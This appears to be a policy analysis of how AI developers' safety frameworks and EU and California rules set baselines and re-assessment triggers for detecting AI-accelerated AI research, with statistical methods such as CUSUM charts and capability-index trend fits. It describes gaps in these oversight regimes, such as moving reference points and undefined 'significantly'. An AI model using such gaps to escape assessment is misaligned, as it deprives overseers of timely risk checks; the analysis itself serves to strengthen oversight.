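F could be a demanding standard, because growth in Epoch AI's capability index almost doubled in 2024, when AI probably still contributed little to research. If Anthropic's own history is similar, doubling F would mean progress nearly four times as fast as from 2022 to early 2024.

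### Reference periods in other thresholds

| Policy or proposal | Compared with | Required change | What has to speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Average of early 2018 to early 2024 | 2 times | Effective compute of the world's best model |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Expected pace and fastest sustained pace, both without much AI help | 2 times | Overall AI capabilities |
| OpenAI, Critical | 2024 | 5 times, for several months | A generation of improvement |
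| Google, acceleration level 1 | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" faster | AI progress |
| Forethought's Davidson | 2020 to 2023 | 3 times | Software progress at one company |

OpenAI's 2024 baseline is recent, so the company should have good records of it. But a single year can be unusual, and in 2024 reasoning models arrived and progress sped up. By Epoch AI's figures, five times the pace of late 2024 would be nearly ten times the pace of the two years before April 2024. OpenAI's threshold of five times the 2024 pace is therefore more than 2.5 times as high as Anthropic's old threshold of twice the 2018–2024 pace.

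Google's threshold implies a fixed baseline but doesn't specify which years. Google could compare progress with the slower years before 2024 or the faster ones after, and a pace substantially faster than in the early years might look ordinary beside the later ones. Google could also move the period forward without rewording its policy, because by 2030 progress in 2027 will be historical too.

#### Forethought's tripled pace

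The Forethought research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) proposed treating AI as very dangerous once it could triple a company's pace of software progress compared with 2020–23. Software progress here covers better algorithms, data, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, but not extra chips. If a company used to halve the training compute needed for a given capability every 12 months, tripling the pace would mean halving it every four months, which would cut it to an eighth after a year.

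Davidson compares such an eightfold gain to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without more training compute, but starting from models that are already extremely capable. He also thinks a tripled pace would probably require AI that can automate more than three quarters of research tasks. He calls the note rough and offers both judgments as reasons for concern, not measurements.

In Anthropic's example, tripling the pace of software progress is equivalent to doubling the pace of overall progress, which is Anthropic's threshold. If software efficiency normally triples each year, tripling that pace gives 27-fold growth in a year. With compute still tripling, the total is 27 × 3 = 81, Anthropic's figure for doubled overall progress. The match depends on software and compute contributing equally to normal growth, but it shows why the definition of a threshold has to specify which kind of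 progress it covers as well as which years.

Davidson's warning sign comes before the tripling, when the pace of progress doubles. He thinks a company should then pause development unless it already has strong protections in place. To avoid reacting to a lucky streak, he looks for three years of normal progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. If AI is very likely the cause, one year of progress in six months is enough. He thinks companies should measure software progress every two months, starting now, because detecting a doubling requires a record of the earlier pace.

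### What a fixed baseline costs

#### Old periods are hard to measure

A company cannot now log how its researchers spent their time in 2019. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so for much of its original reference period it had no research of its own to measure. It had to use industry estimates and add a guess for post-training gains. But it can run the same tests with the same tools on its newest model and the previous one in the same week. This makes the moving baseline better for detecting a sudden jump at one release.

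METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace shows how much the comparison can matter even for recent years. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the pace had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Two summaries of the result also differ on the earlier period. Cotra writes that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as in the twelve months before, while *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

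Either period includes several months when Anthropic's staff already had a coding agent. A recent baseline like this is easier to measure, but it may already include some of the acceleration it is meant to detect. If AI had already made research 10% faster during the comparison period, a pace that looked doubled would be 2.2 times the pace without AI.

It can also be unclear whether the trend has changed. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. A single jump raises the average pace of any period that contains it, so a company that compares two averages should also check whether progress was fast throughout the later period.

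#### The measure can lose its meaning

Effective compute expresses better methods as an amount of extra computing power. That makes sense when researchers could have reached the same result with the old methods and a bigger training run. It makes less sense for a model that works alone for hours on a research project. The methods of 2018 might not have produced such a model with any amount of computing power, in which case the gain since 2018 has no definite size.

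Benchmarks also go out of date. A test that distinguished the models of 2020 is useless if every current model gets full marks, and models from 2020 would score zero on most current tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Economists have a similar problem with price indices, because people stop buying some goods and start buying others. They solve it by comparing each period with the one before, using goods available in both, and multiplying the results. An AI company could do the same with tests that suit each pair of neighbouring models. In the nine-release series, multiplying nine gains of 1.08 would recover the full doubling. However, a small bias would repeat in every comparison. If the tests miss a quarter of each gain and show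 6% instead of 8%, the final product is about 1.7 instead of 2.0. Occasionally running an old model through the newest tests, even if it does badly, would help check the multiplied result.

#### Developers can redefine the baseline

A fixed baseline protects against drift only as long as it stays fixed, and a company can rewrite its own voluntary policy. Anthropic's test went through three wordings between February and July 2026. The changes do not look like an attempt to escape the threshold. Anthropic published an explanation with each one, and the July wording was the strictest about what counts as a doubling. Zinner reported that the company still determined four months later that it had met that test. But the changes show that a company can move the baseline just as the measurement is getting close to it.

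Anthropic's policy has some protection against careless or self-serving changes. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

These rules cover changes to the text, but since version 3.1 much of the baseline has been outside it. Only better measurement can change the figure for the average pace of 2018–2024, but Anthropic's staff can revise their estimate of the pace without AI whenever they change their minds about how much extra chips or new employees contribute. F depends on when they think AI's help became "significant", because a later date lets more of the recent fast progress count as unaided. The policy also doesn't specify the length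 of a model generation in months. Even a reasonable judgment on any of these points could move the threshold.

Publishing E and F, with the data behind them, would let outsiders notice such changes. A company that changes its baseline could also keep reporting its pace against the old one for another year or two. Readers could then see how much of any change in the acceleration factor came from the research and how much from the new baseline.

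## When accumulated change should trigger a new assessment

A fixed baseline reveals a gradual change only when someone measures against it. If a company checks its pace once a year, the pace could double between checks without anyone tightening the safeguards. Safety frameworks therefore need rules for when to assess again. The leading developers first based these rules on effective compute, but their current rules depend mostly on dates, events or a judgment that something has changed significantly.

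### The parts of a trigger

A re-assessment trigger specifies what to count, where to start counting, how much change requires a new assessment, and what resets the count. For example, a car might be due for servicing 15,000 km after its last full service, and topping up the oil in between doesn't reset the count.

Anthropic's March 2025 policy required a new comprehensive assessment once effective compute had grown fourfold since the last model assessed comprehensively. The company used quick preliminary tests, on existing models as well as new ones, to track this growth. A model below the fourfold threshold needed no further testing, but growth was still measured from the last comprehensive assessment, not from the preliminary test.

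Suppose a company makes five updates, each of which multiplies effective compute by 1.35:

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from this update | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Growth since the last full assessment | 1.35 | 1.82 | 2.46 | 3.32 | 4.48 |

A rule that requires a new assessment after fourfold cumulative growth would trigger one at the fifth update, when total growth reaches about 4.5-fold. If the rule instead required fourfold growth from a single update, it would never trigger an assessment.

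After the assessment, the count starts again from the fifth update. This moving baseline determines only when to test, and the test itself can still compare the model with a fixed level of danger. If assessors compared the model only with the last one they assessed, they could again miss gains that build up gradually, with each step now a factor of 4.5 instead of 1.35.

### Counting growth or counting months

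The time a company takes to reach a trigger depends on how fast its effective compute grows:

months until the trigger = 12 × log(trigger) ÷ log(growth per year)

The table uses Anthropic's illustrative figures of ninefold growth in a normal year and 81-fold growth in a year at double the normal pace. The last column shows how much growth a company would miss if it tested on a fixed six-month schedule.

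| Growth per year | Twofold trigger | Fourfold trigger | Sixfold trigger | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 3-fold |
| 81-fold | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 9-fold |

When research speeds up, a growth trigger fires more often, while a calendar trigger allows more change to accumulate between tests. But a calendar trigger still works when the company can't measure the change. It makes sense to use both and reassess when either one fires. With a fourfold growth trigger and a six-month limit, the calendar trigger fires first if growth is ninefold a year, and the growth trigger fires first above 16-fold a year.

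A growth trigger fires every 7.6 months even at the normal pace, so it does not detect acceleration by itself. The company can detect acceleration by tracking the time between firings. If that time shrinks from 7.6 months to 3.8, the acceleration factor is 2.

Effective compute also keeps growing during the assessment. Anthropic's policy said that the testing and the decision should ideally finish within about a month of reaching the trigger. In that month, effective compute grows by another 20% at the normal pace and 44% at double the pace. At the faster pace, the company would be deciding about a fourfold increase when the actual increase was almost sixfold.

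### How Anthropic's rule changed

#### From three months to six

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It also called for a sixfold buffer, so the tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase below the dangerous level. Testing at every fourfold increase left room for a further 1.5-fold increase during delays. That margin lasts about two months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and about one month if it grows 81-fold.

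In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six. In its review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It thought the delay had improved the results because staff had more time to draw out what the models could do. According to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval had also forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

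The same revision dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic had found that it couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, and it switched to informal forecasts of how much the test results would improve with further work.

These are good reasons, since a rushed test that underestimates a model is worse than a slightly later one that doesn't. But the longer interval also gave models more time to improve without being tested. If post-training gains multiply effective compute by 3 each year, as Anthropic informally estimated, they add about 30% in three months and 70% in six. Because the buffer was lost at the same time, nobody could say whether 70% was too much.

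The 2025 text had two provisions that partly made up for this. The officer responsible for the policy could order a comprehensive assessment at any time. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. A smaller step makes sense near the threshold because the same amount of growth matters more there.

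#### A fixed reference model

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level research, but found it increasingly hard to rule out that the model had crossed it without relying on subjective judgments.

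The baseline for this trigger stayed at Opus 4.5, so any later model that was clearly better than Opus 4.5 would need a report, even if it was barely better than its predecessor. This prevented small gains from adding up without a report, but it also meant that practically every new frontier model would need one.

#### Regular Risk Reports

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the old triggers with a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Sometimes a model came close to a threshold, and the tests didn't show whether it had crossed it. A laboratory trial on biological risks didn't settle the question either, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The company had also found it useful to write an early version of a Risk Report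 in May 2025.

Those are reasons to describe the overall risk regularly instead of asking only whether one model has crossed a threshold. They don't explain why the fourfold trigger had to be removed, and Anthropic doesn't discuss it in its announcement. A company could publish a report every six months or after fourfold growth, whichever came first.

The consequences of a late assessment have also changed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Under that commitment, a late test could have led the company to train past the point where it had promised to stop. Under the current policy, a late report mainly delays an explanation of the risks and the start of the measures planned for that stage.

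### Gaps in the current rule

Each Risk Report describes the situation on a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced coverage dates in July 2026 so that its reports could be thorough without having to include last-minute developments. The coverage date for the August report was July 15. Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

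The lag is greatest just before the next report comes out, when the last one can describe a situation seven months old. In seven months, effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold at the normal pace (ninefold a year) and about 13-fold at double that pace (81-fold a year). So the schedule is roughly equivalent to the old fourfold trigger at the normal pace and much weaker at double the pace.

Anthropic fills part of this gap with extra analyses of individual models. It publishes one when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from research automation or from misalignment (the model acting on bad goals).

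#### A reference point that moves with each release

Earlier system cards count as public analyses when deciding whether an extra analysis is due, so each new card can move the reference point. In the example of nine releases that each speed up research by 8%, if each system card covers the relevant risks, the ninth model only has to be compared with the first eight. It may not be significantly more capable than the eighth, in which case no extra analysis would be due, even though the nine releases together double the speed of research. That doubling would have to be identified in the regular Risk Report.

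Comparing each new model only with those in the last Risk Report would fix this. Anthropic already uses that comparison to decide which internal models a Risk Report must include. If models are released every two months and reports every six months, the comparison would cover three releases and a total gain of 26%.

#### No definition of "significantly"

The policy doesn't define "significantly". Careful people could disagree about whether a 26% gain qualifies, and the people who decide work for the company that would have to write the analysis. The fourfold trigger also involved judgment, since someone had to estimate effective compute, but the company had stated the threshold in advance.

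At minimum, Anthropic requires a Risk Report to cover any internal model it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research as of the coverage date. This requirement is clearer but takes effect late, because AI can greatly speed up research while people still direct it.

#### Models in use before any report

A company can use a model in its research for weeks or months before anyone outside learns about it. The 30-day period for an internal model starts when Anthropic determines that the risk is significantly greater, not when staff start using the model. The next Risk Report must review the decision to deploy the model, which helps hold the company to account but can't undo any harm.

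A trigger tied to public releases would never fire for a model that is never released, however much it sped up research. One such model appeared in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes "Model 2" as an unreleased model that staff used heavily and found noticeably better for many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

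Outside review adds more delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5, 16 weeks after the coverage date. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. At double the normal pace, effective compute would grow about 3.9-fold in 16 weeks, almost enough to trigger another assessment under the old fourfold rule.

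#### No trigger for the overall pace

The extra analyses cover individual models, but one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the overall pace of progress. If better tools and more agents doubled that pace without a new model, the policy would not clearly require an analysis before the next Risk Report. The company can still act earlier. According to Zinner, it announced in November that it had met the threshold, one day after the date on a system card in which it found that its newest model had not met it.

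A trigger based on the pace itself would close this gap. For example, a company could estimate its acceleration factor every month and begin a full assessment whenever the estimate had risen by 0.2 since the last assessment. It would then assess at about 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and so on, whether the gains came from models, tools or working habits.

### Other developers' triggers

OpenAI's first framework, dated December 18, 2023 in the AI policy database AGORA (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*), set a shorter interval than Anthropic's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's promise to evaluate frontier models at every twofold increase in effective compute during training. One large training run can multiply effective compute by much more than two, so a company that waited until the end to test might find that it had passed several triggers at once. Google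 DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

METR's comparison of safety frameworks, updated in December 2025, quotes the rules that replaced these, along with those of several other companies.

| Developer | First interval | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold growth or three months | Risk Report every three to six months, plus extra analyses |
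| OpenAI | Twofold growth | New or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses |
| Google | Sixfold growth or three months of fine-tuning | First outside release, then versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

OpenAI's rule covers, for example, significant agents that it deploys only internally, major new features for an existing model, and small updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The word "unexpectedly" could be a loophole, because a company that expects 1.35-fold growth from every update will not be surprised by any of them. The general rule is better protection because it applies to any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, so the fifth update would qualify if the total had come close enough. But someone has to check this even for updates that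 look routine.

Google's rule doesn't specify whether a version must be materially better than the previous version or than the last one Google assessed to require a new assessment. Google's stated reason for the rule is that a material change may undermine the earlier case for accepting the risks. That case was about the model Google assessed, which suggests that new versions should be compared with that model. If each version were compared only with the previous one, a series of small updates would never require a new assessment.

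Amazon re-evaluates deployed models before any major update that could meaningfully enhance their capabilities. This test also seems to apply to each update separately, so several minor updates could add up without triggering a re-evaluation. However, Amazon does evaluate every new frontier model before deployment.

Two other companies still reassess models on a fixed schedule. At least every six months, Microsoft runs a first round of tests on the models its framework covers, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It assesses any model with frontier capabilities in more depth. The South Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, and suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance. Naver's combination of a fixed interval and a performance multiple resembles the triggers that Anthropic and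 Google gave up.

### What effective compute fails to count

Effective compute was a reasonable measure when most progress came from larger training runs. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement in a pretrained model's performance that K times as much training compute would produce. A pretrained model has finished its main training run but not the later stages. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during that run, using a weighted mix of data on relevant subjects such as coding and science. It called this an open research question and warned that it might switch to another metric.

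Reinforcement learning fits this definition badly. It comes after pretraining, and it can make a model far better at long research tasks while hardly changing its score on the data used to track pretraining. Researchers could ask how much extra pretraining would produce the same gain, but the answer differs from task to task. If reinforcement learning is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining on coding and to no increase on writing, the overall figure depends on how much weight each task gets.

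Inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working, causes a similar problem. If a company gives each agent ten times as much inference compute without further training, effective compute stays the same, but performance can improve a lot. On one set of coding problems, the scaffold LATS improved GPT-3.5's performance more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. An increase that large would have been more than enough to trigger a new assessment at a fourfold threshold.

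Anthropic treated six months of gradual gains as enough to trigger a new assessment. It used calendar time because it had no metric for the size of the gains. A fixed interval is crude, but it triggers an assessment even when nobody can measure the gains.

For research automation, a company could also measure how much AI it uses in research. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. A rule requiring a new assessment each time that share quadrupled would have triggered three, at 4, 16 and 64 times the starting level. Using more AI doesn't necessarily speed up research, so some of these assessments might find little change. That is acceptable if the first step is a quick preliminary test, as it was in Anthropic's old policy.

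### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. As METR quotes it, the Code calls for quick evaluations at suitable trigger points, defined for example by time, training compute, inference compute or the tools and access a model has. If the results warrant it, the developer widens the assessment or repeats the full process.

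A developer must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". For its most capable models on the market, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

This is the broadest of the current rules, since changes in inference compute and tools can trigger a new evaluation even when the model is unchanged. It is also cumulative in principle, because the test is whether the developer's existing case still holds, so five small changes count together until the developer updates that case. But the Code leaves the exact trigger points to the developer, and the six-month rule applies only once a model is on the market. A company could therefore gain a lot from an internal model before the six-month rule applied to it.

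The Code also lets a developer rely on an earlier assessment of a similar model. A new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" if it brings no new risk scenarios, scores at most negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and has no known differences that would raise the risk. The developer can then skip some steps, such as independent external evaluation.

Such a rule saves pointless work, but it would be dangerous if developers could chain the comparisons. With a margin of 2% per comparison, the twentieth model in a chain could score almost 50% higher than the first. The Code limits this by generally requiring the reference model to have gone through the full process itself, so every later model has to stay within 2% of a properly assessed one. The Emirati company G42 has a similar rule in its framework. G42 presumes that a model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant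 public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitively below that threshold.

The AI Act itself contains a cumulative count, but for a different purpose. It presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category once the total computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ operations, including the main run, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If the main run takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations and the other stages take 3 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the model exceeds the threshold even though no single stage does.

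This stops a developer from avoiding the rules by splitting up the training of one model. But it does not add up gains across separately trained models or account for better algorithms, and there is no second threshold at, say, four times the first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, depends on legal compute thresholds like this one, but the company's *Preparedness Framework* does not.

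#### California

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law leaves it to each developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer that compared each version only with the one before could make many small modifications without any of them counting as substantial.

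The rule on internal use is more relevant to research automation. Every three months, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They can choose another reasonable schedule if they tell the office. The three-month interval is as short as the one Anthropic abandoned in 2024, and it applies whether or not a developer releases a model. But the rule only requires developers to submit summaries on that schedule, not to make new assessments. If a company's own framework did not call for a new assessment that quarter, the company could have nothing new to send, even if its research had sped up considerably.

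## Detecting slow acceleration in noisy measurements

A company has to notice a change in the pace of progress before it can act on it. Every measurement contains some error, and if the pace rises by less than that error between one model and the next, a company that tests each new model will usually miss the rise, and can keep missing it release after release. Factories have a similar problem when a machine drifts slowly out of adjustment, and engineers have developed charts to detect the drift.

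### The error in one model's score

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. In September 2026 it gave these scores for three successive models, along with 95% intervals that show how much each score varies with the choice of benchmarks:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
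| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

The intervals overlap almost completely. Each is about 10 points wide, while the total gain from the first model to the third is 2.5 points. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a Forecasting AI Futures blog post on Anthropic's figures, the company's models gained about 15.5 points a year before Claude Mythos Preview. Each interval therefore spans nearly eight months of progress at that rate. The models share many benchmarks, so comparisons between them are probably somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest.

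At 15.5 points a year, a company that releases a model every two months gains about 2.6 points per release. If each release speeds up research by 8%, the next gains are 2.8 points, 3.0 points and so on. Each gain is only 0.2 to 0.4 points larger than the one before, which is too small to detect when measurements have errors of several points. But after nine of these larger gains, the models have gained about 35 points instead of the 23 they would have gained at the old pace, and a 12-point difference is large enough to detect.

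### Shewhart and CUSUM charts

The simplest tool in industrial quality control is the Shewhart chart, which the American engineer Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s. It plots each measurement against limits set three standard deviations (a measure of how much measurements usually vary) above and below the normal level. A point outside the limits is a signal that something has changed. Each point is tested separately, so ten slightly high readings in a row produce no signal.

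The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up small deviations, and Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes its main use as detecting a gradual shift or trend. To watch for a rise, the user calculates after each measurement:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k), with yₜ = (xₜ − μ₀) ÷ σ

Here xₜ is the new measurement, μ₀ is the normal level, σ is the standard deviation, and C is the running sum, which starts at 0. Subtracting the allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up. C can't fall below zero, so a few low readings can't offset a later rise. The chart signals when C exceeds a limit h.

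For example, suppose a research team normally finishes 50 experiments a month, with a standard deviation of 5. With the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5, ten invented months might look like this:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments (x) | 51 | 46 | 55 | 54 | 58 | 52 | 59 | 56 | 53 | 60 |
| Deviation (y) | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
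| Cumulative sum (C) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

In month 5, for instance, C is 0.8 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.9. The CUSUM signals in month 10. The Shewhart chart would signal only in a month with more than 65 experiments, and no month comes close to that number.

The statistics software company JMP lists how many measurements each chart needs on average before it signals:

| True shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
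|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

After a shift of half a standard deviation, each point has about a 0.64% chance of falling outside the Shewhart limits, so the chart takes an average of about 155 points (1 ÷ 0.0064) to signal. The CUSUM detects this shift four times as fast and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large jumps, so it makes sense to use both.

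The common settings are not the best for a shift this small. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect, which is 0.25 here. By a standard approximation, k = 0.25 and h = 8 would cut the detection time from 38 measurements to about 29, with about as many false alarms as the Shewhart chart.

As with a trend baseline, either chart works only if the normal level stays fixed.

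### What to do with a handful of releases a year

These detection times are counts of measurements. A developer that releases six models a year and takes one measurement per release would need more than six years to collect 38 measurements and about 26 years to collect 155, so even the CUSUM is far too slow at detecting a shift of half a standard deviation.

One solution is to measure something more often. With weekly records of finished experiments or of the time staff spend on each task, 38 measurements take about nine months. But the detection times assume the errors are independent. A deadline that keeps everyone busy for a month raises four weekly readings together and can cause a false alarm. Retesting the same model every week wouldn't help much, because any bias in the benchmarks would be the same each time.

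A company that uses a capability index can also compare the latest score with one from a fixed starting point. If one model's score is 2 points too high, its measured gain is 2 points too large and the next model's gain is 2 points too small, so these errors cancel when the company adds up the gains. The total gain contains only the errors in the first and last scores, however many releases lie between them. The extra progress from a faster pace keeps growing, while the error stays about the same size.

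This gives a rough idea of how long a faster pace must last before it shows. Anthropic's intervals imply a standard error of about 2.5 points per score, or about 3.5 points for the difference between two scores if their errors are independent. Suppose the company wants the extra progress to be twice that, or 7 points, before it concludes that the pace has risen:

| Acceleration factor | Extra points per year | Time until the extra reaches 7 points |
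|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 1.2 | 5.6 years |
| 1.25 | 3.9 | 22 months |
| 1.5 | 7.8 | 11 months |
| 2 | 15.5 | 5 months |
| 5 | 62 | 6 weeks |

These times are optimistic because they assume the company knows its old pace exactly. In the nine-release series, where the pace rises gradually, the extra progress passes 7 points only at the eighth release, when the acceleration factor is already 1.85.

### Fitting a trend to a capability index

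Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind Epoch AI's index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as their tests are linked through the scores of other models.

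To look for acceleration, the researchers fit two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, used a computer to select the breakpoint's date, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. On the real data, this method placed the break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just short of the twofold rise they had set as their threshold.

They also tested the method on simulated data. When every model began to improve twice as fast, the method usually detected the change within two to three months. But their example simulation has about 60 models a year, roughly ten times as many as one developer releases in the series above. Noise mattered more than anything else they varied. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

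#### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark becomes less informative well before models reach a perfect score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that starts at the benchmark's difficulty and improves by one unit raises its score from 50% to 73%. A model that starts three units above that difficulty and improves by the same amount only goes from 95% to 98%. If a few of the benchmark's official answers are wrong, they may hide even that 3-point gain.

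In April 2026, Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which made the model's index score uncertain. The September intervals are also lopsided. The one for Mythos 5.1 extends about 4 points below the score and 7 points above it. Easy tests would produce this pattern because they can rule out that a model is much weaker than its score, but not that it is much stronger.

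By September, recent models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated research tests. The company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. Adding harder benchmarks helps, but Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard the newest ones are, because few models have done well on them yet.

#### Start dates and the choice of models

The measured pace depends on how far back the data goes. Ho and colleagues estimated 0.55 units a year using data from 2023 onwards, but 0.42 when they included the sparser data from 2019 to 2022. Including the earlier data also reduced the estimated acceleration in 2024 from 1.95 times to about 1.7 times.

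Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview show how much the choice of breakpoint can matter when there are few models. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

The choice of models also affects the measured trend. Anthropic's trend includes only models that beat all its earlier ones. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, landed on the old trend, as Forecasting AI Futures points out, but it would be excluded because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. A trend made only of record-breaking models can also seem to accelerate because a company releases models more often. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for this by drawing lines between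 successive records and counting every day equally, and its main conclusions held.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. They mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a change. Several accelerating curves fitted about equally well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

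Later models help distinguish a single jump from a lasting acceleration. Their distance above the old trend line stays the same after a jump but keeps growing if the acceleration lasts. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was above the old line by about the same margin as other recent models of its class, and saw no further acceleration. This comparison was impossible in April, when Mythos Preview was the only model of that class.

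### A fivefold threshold in three steps

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses this kind of measurement to set a threshold for all developers, which is met when AI progress is at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.

1. **Quantify progress.** The assessor uses Epoch AI's index, because it does not saturate as long as some of its benchmarks are still hard.
2. **Fit a baseline trend.** The assessor fits a line to the company's scores over a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone, and takes its slope r₀ as the normal pace.
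3. **Test the newest model.** The assessor divides the gain since the company's previous frontier model by the time between the two releases. If they came out less than three months apart, the assessor goes back to an earlier model. The company has crossed the threshold if the result is at least 5 × r₀.

For Mythos Preview, the procedure uses Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, as the comparison. The score rose from 145 to 161 over that period, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. The normal pace, based on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16.4 points a year, so the ratio was 2.7 and the model did not cross the threshold.

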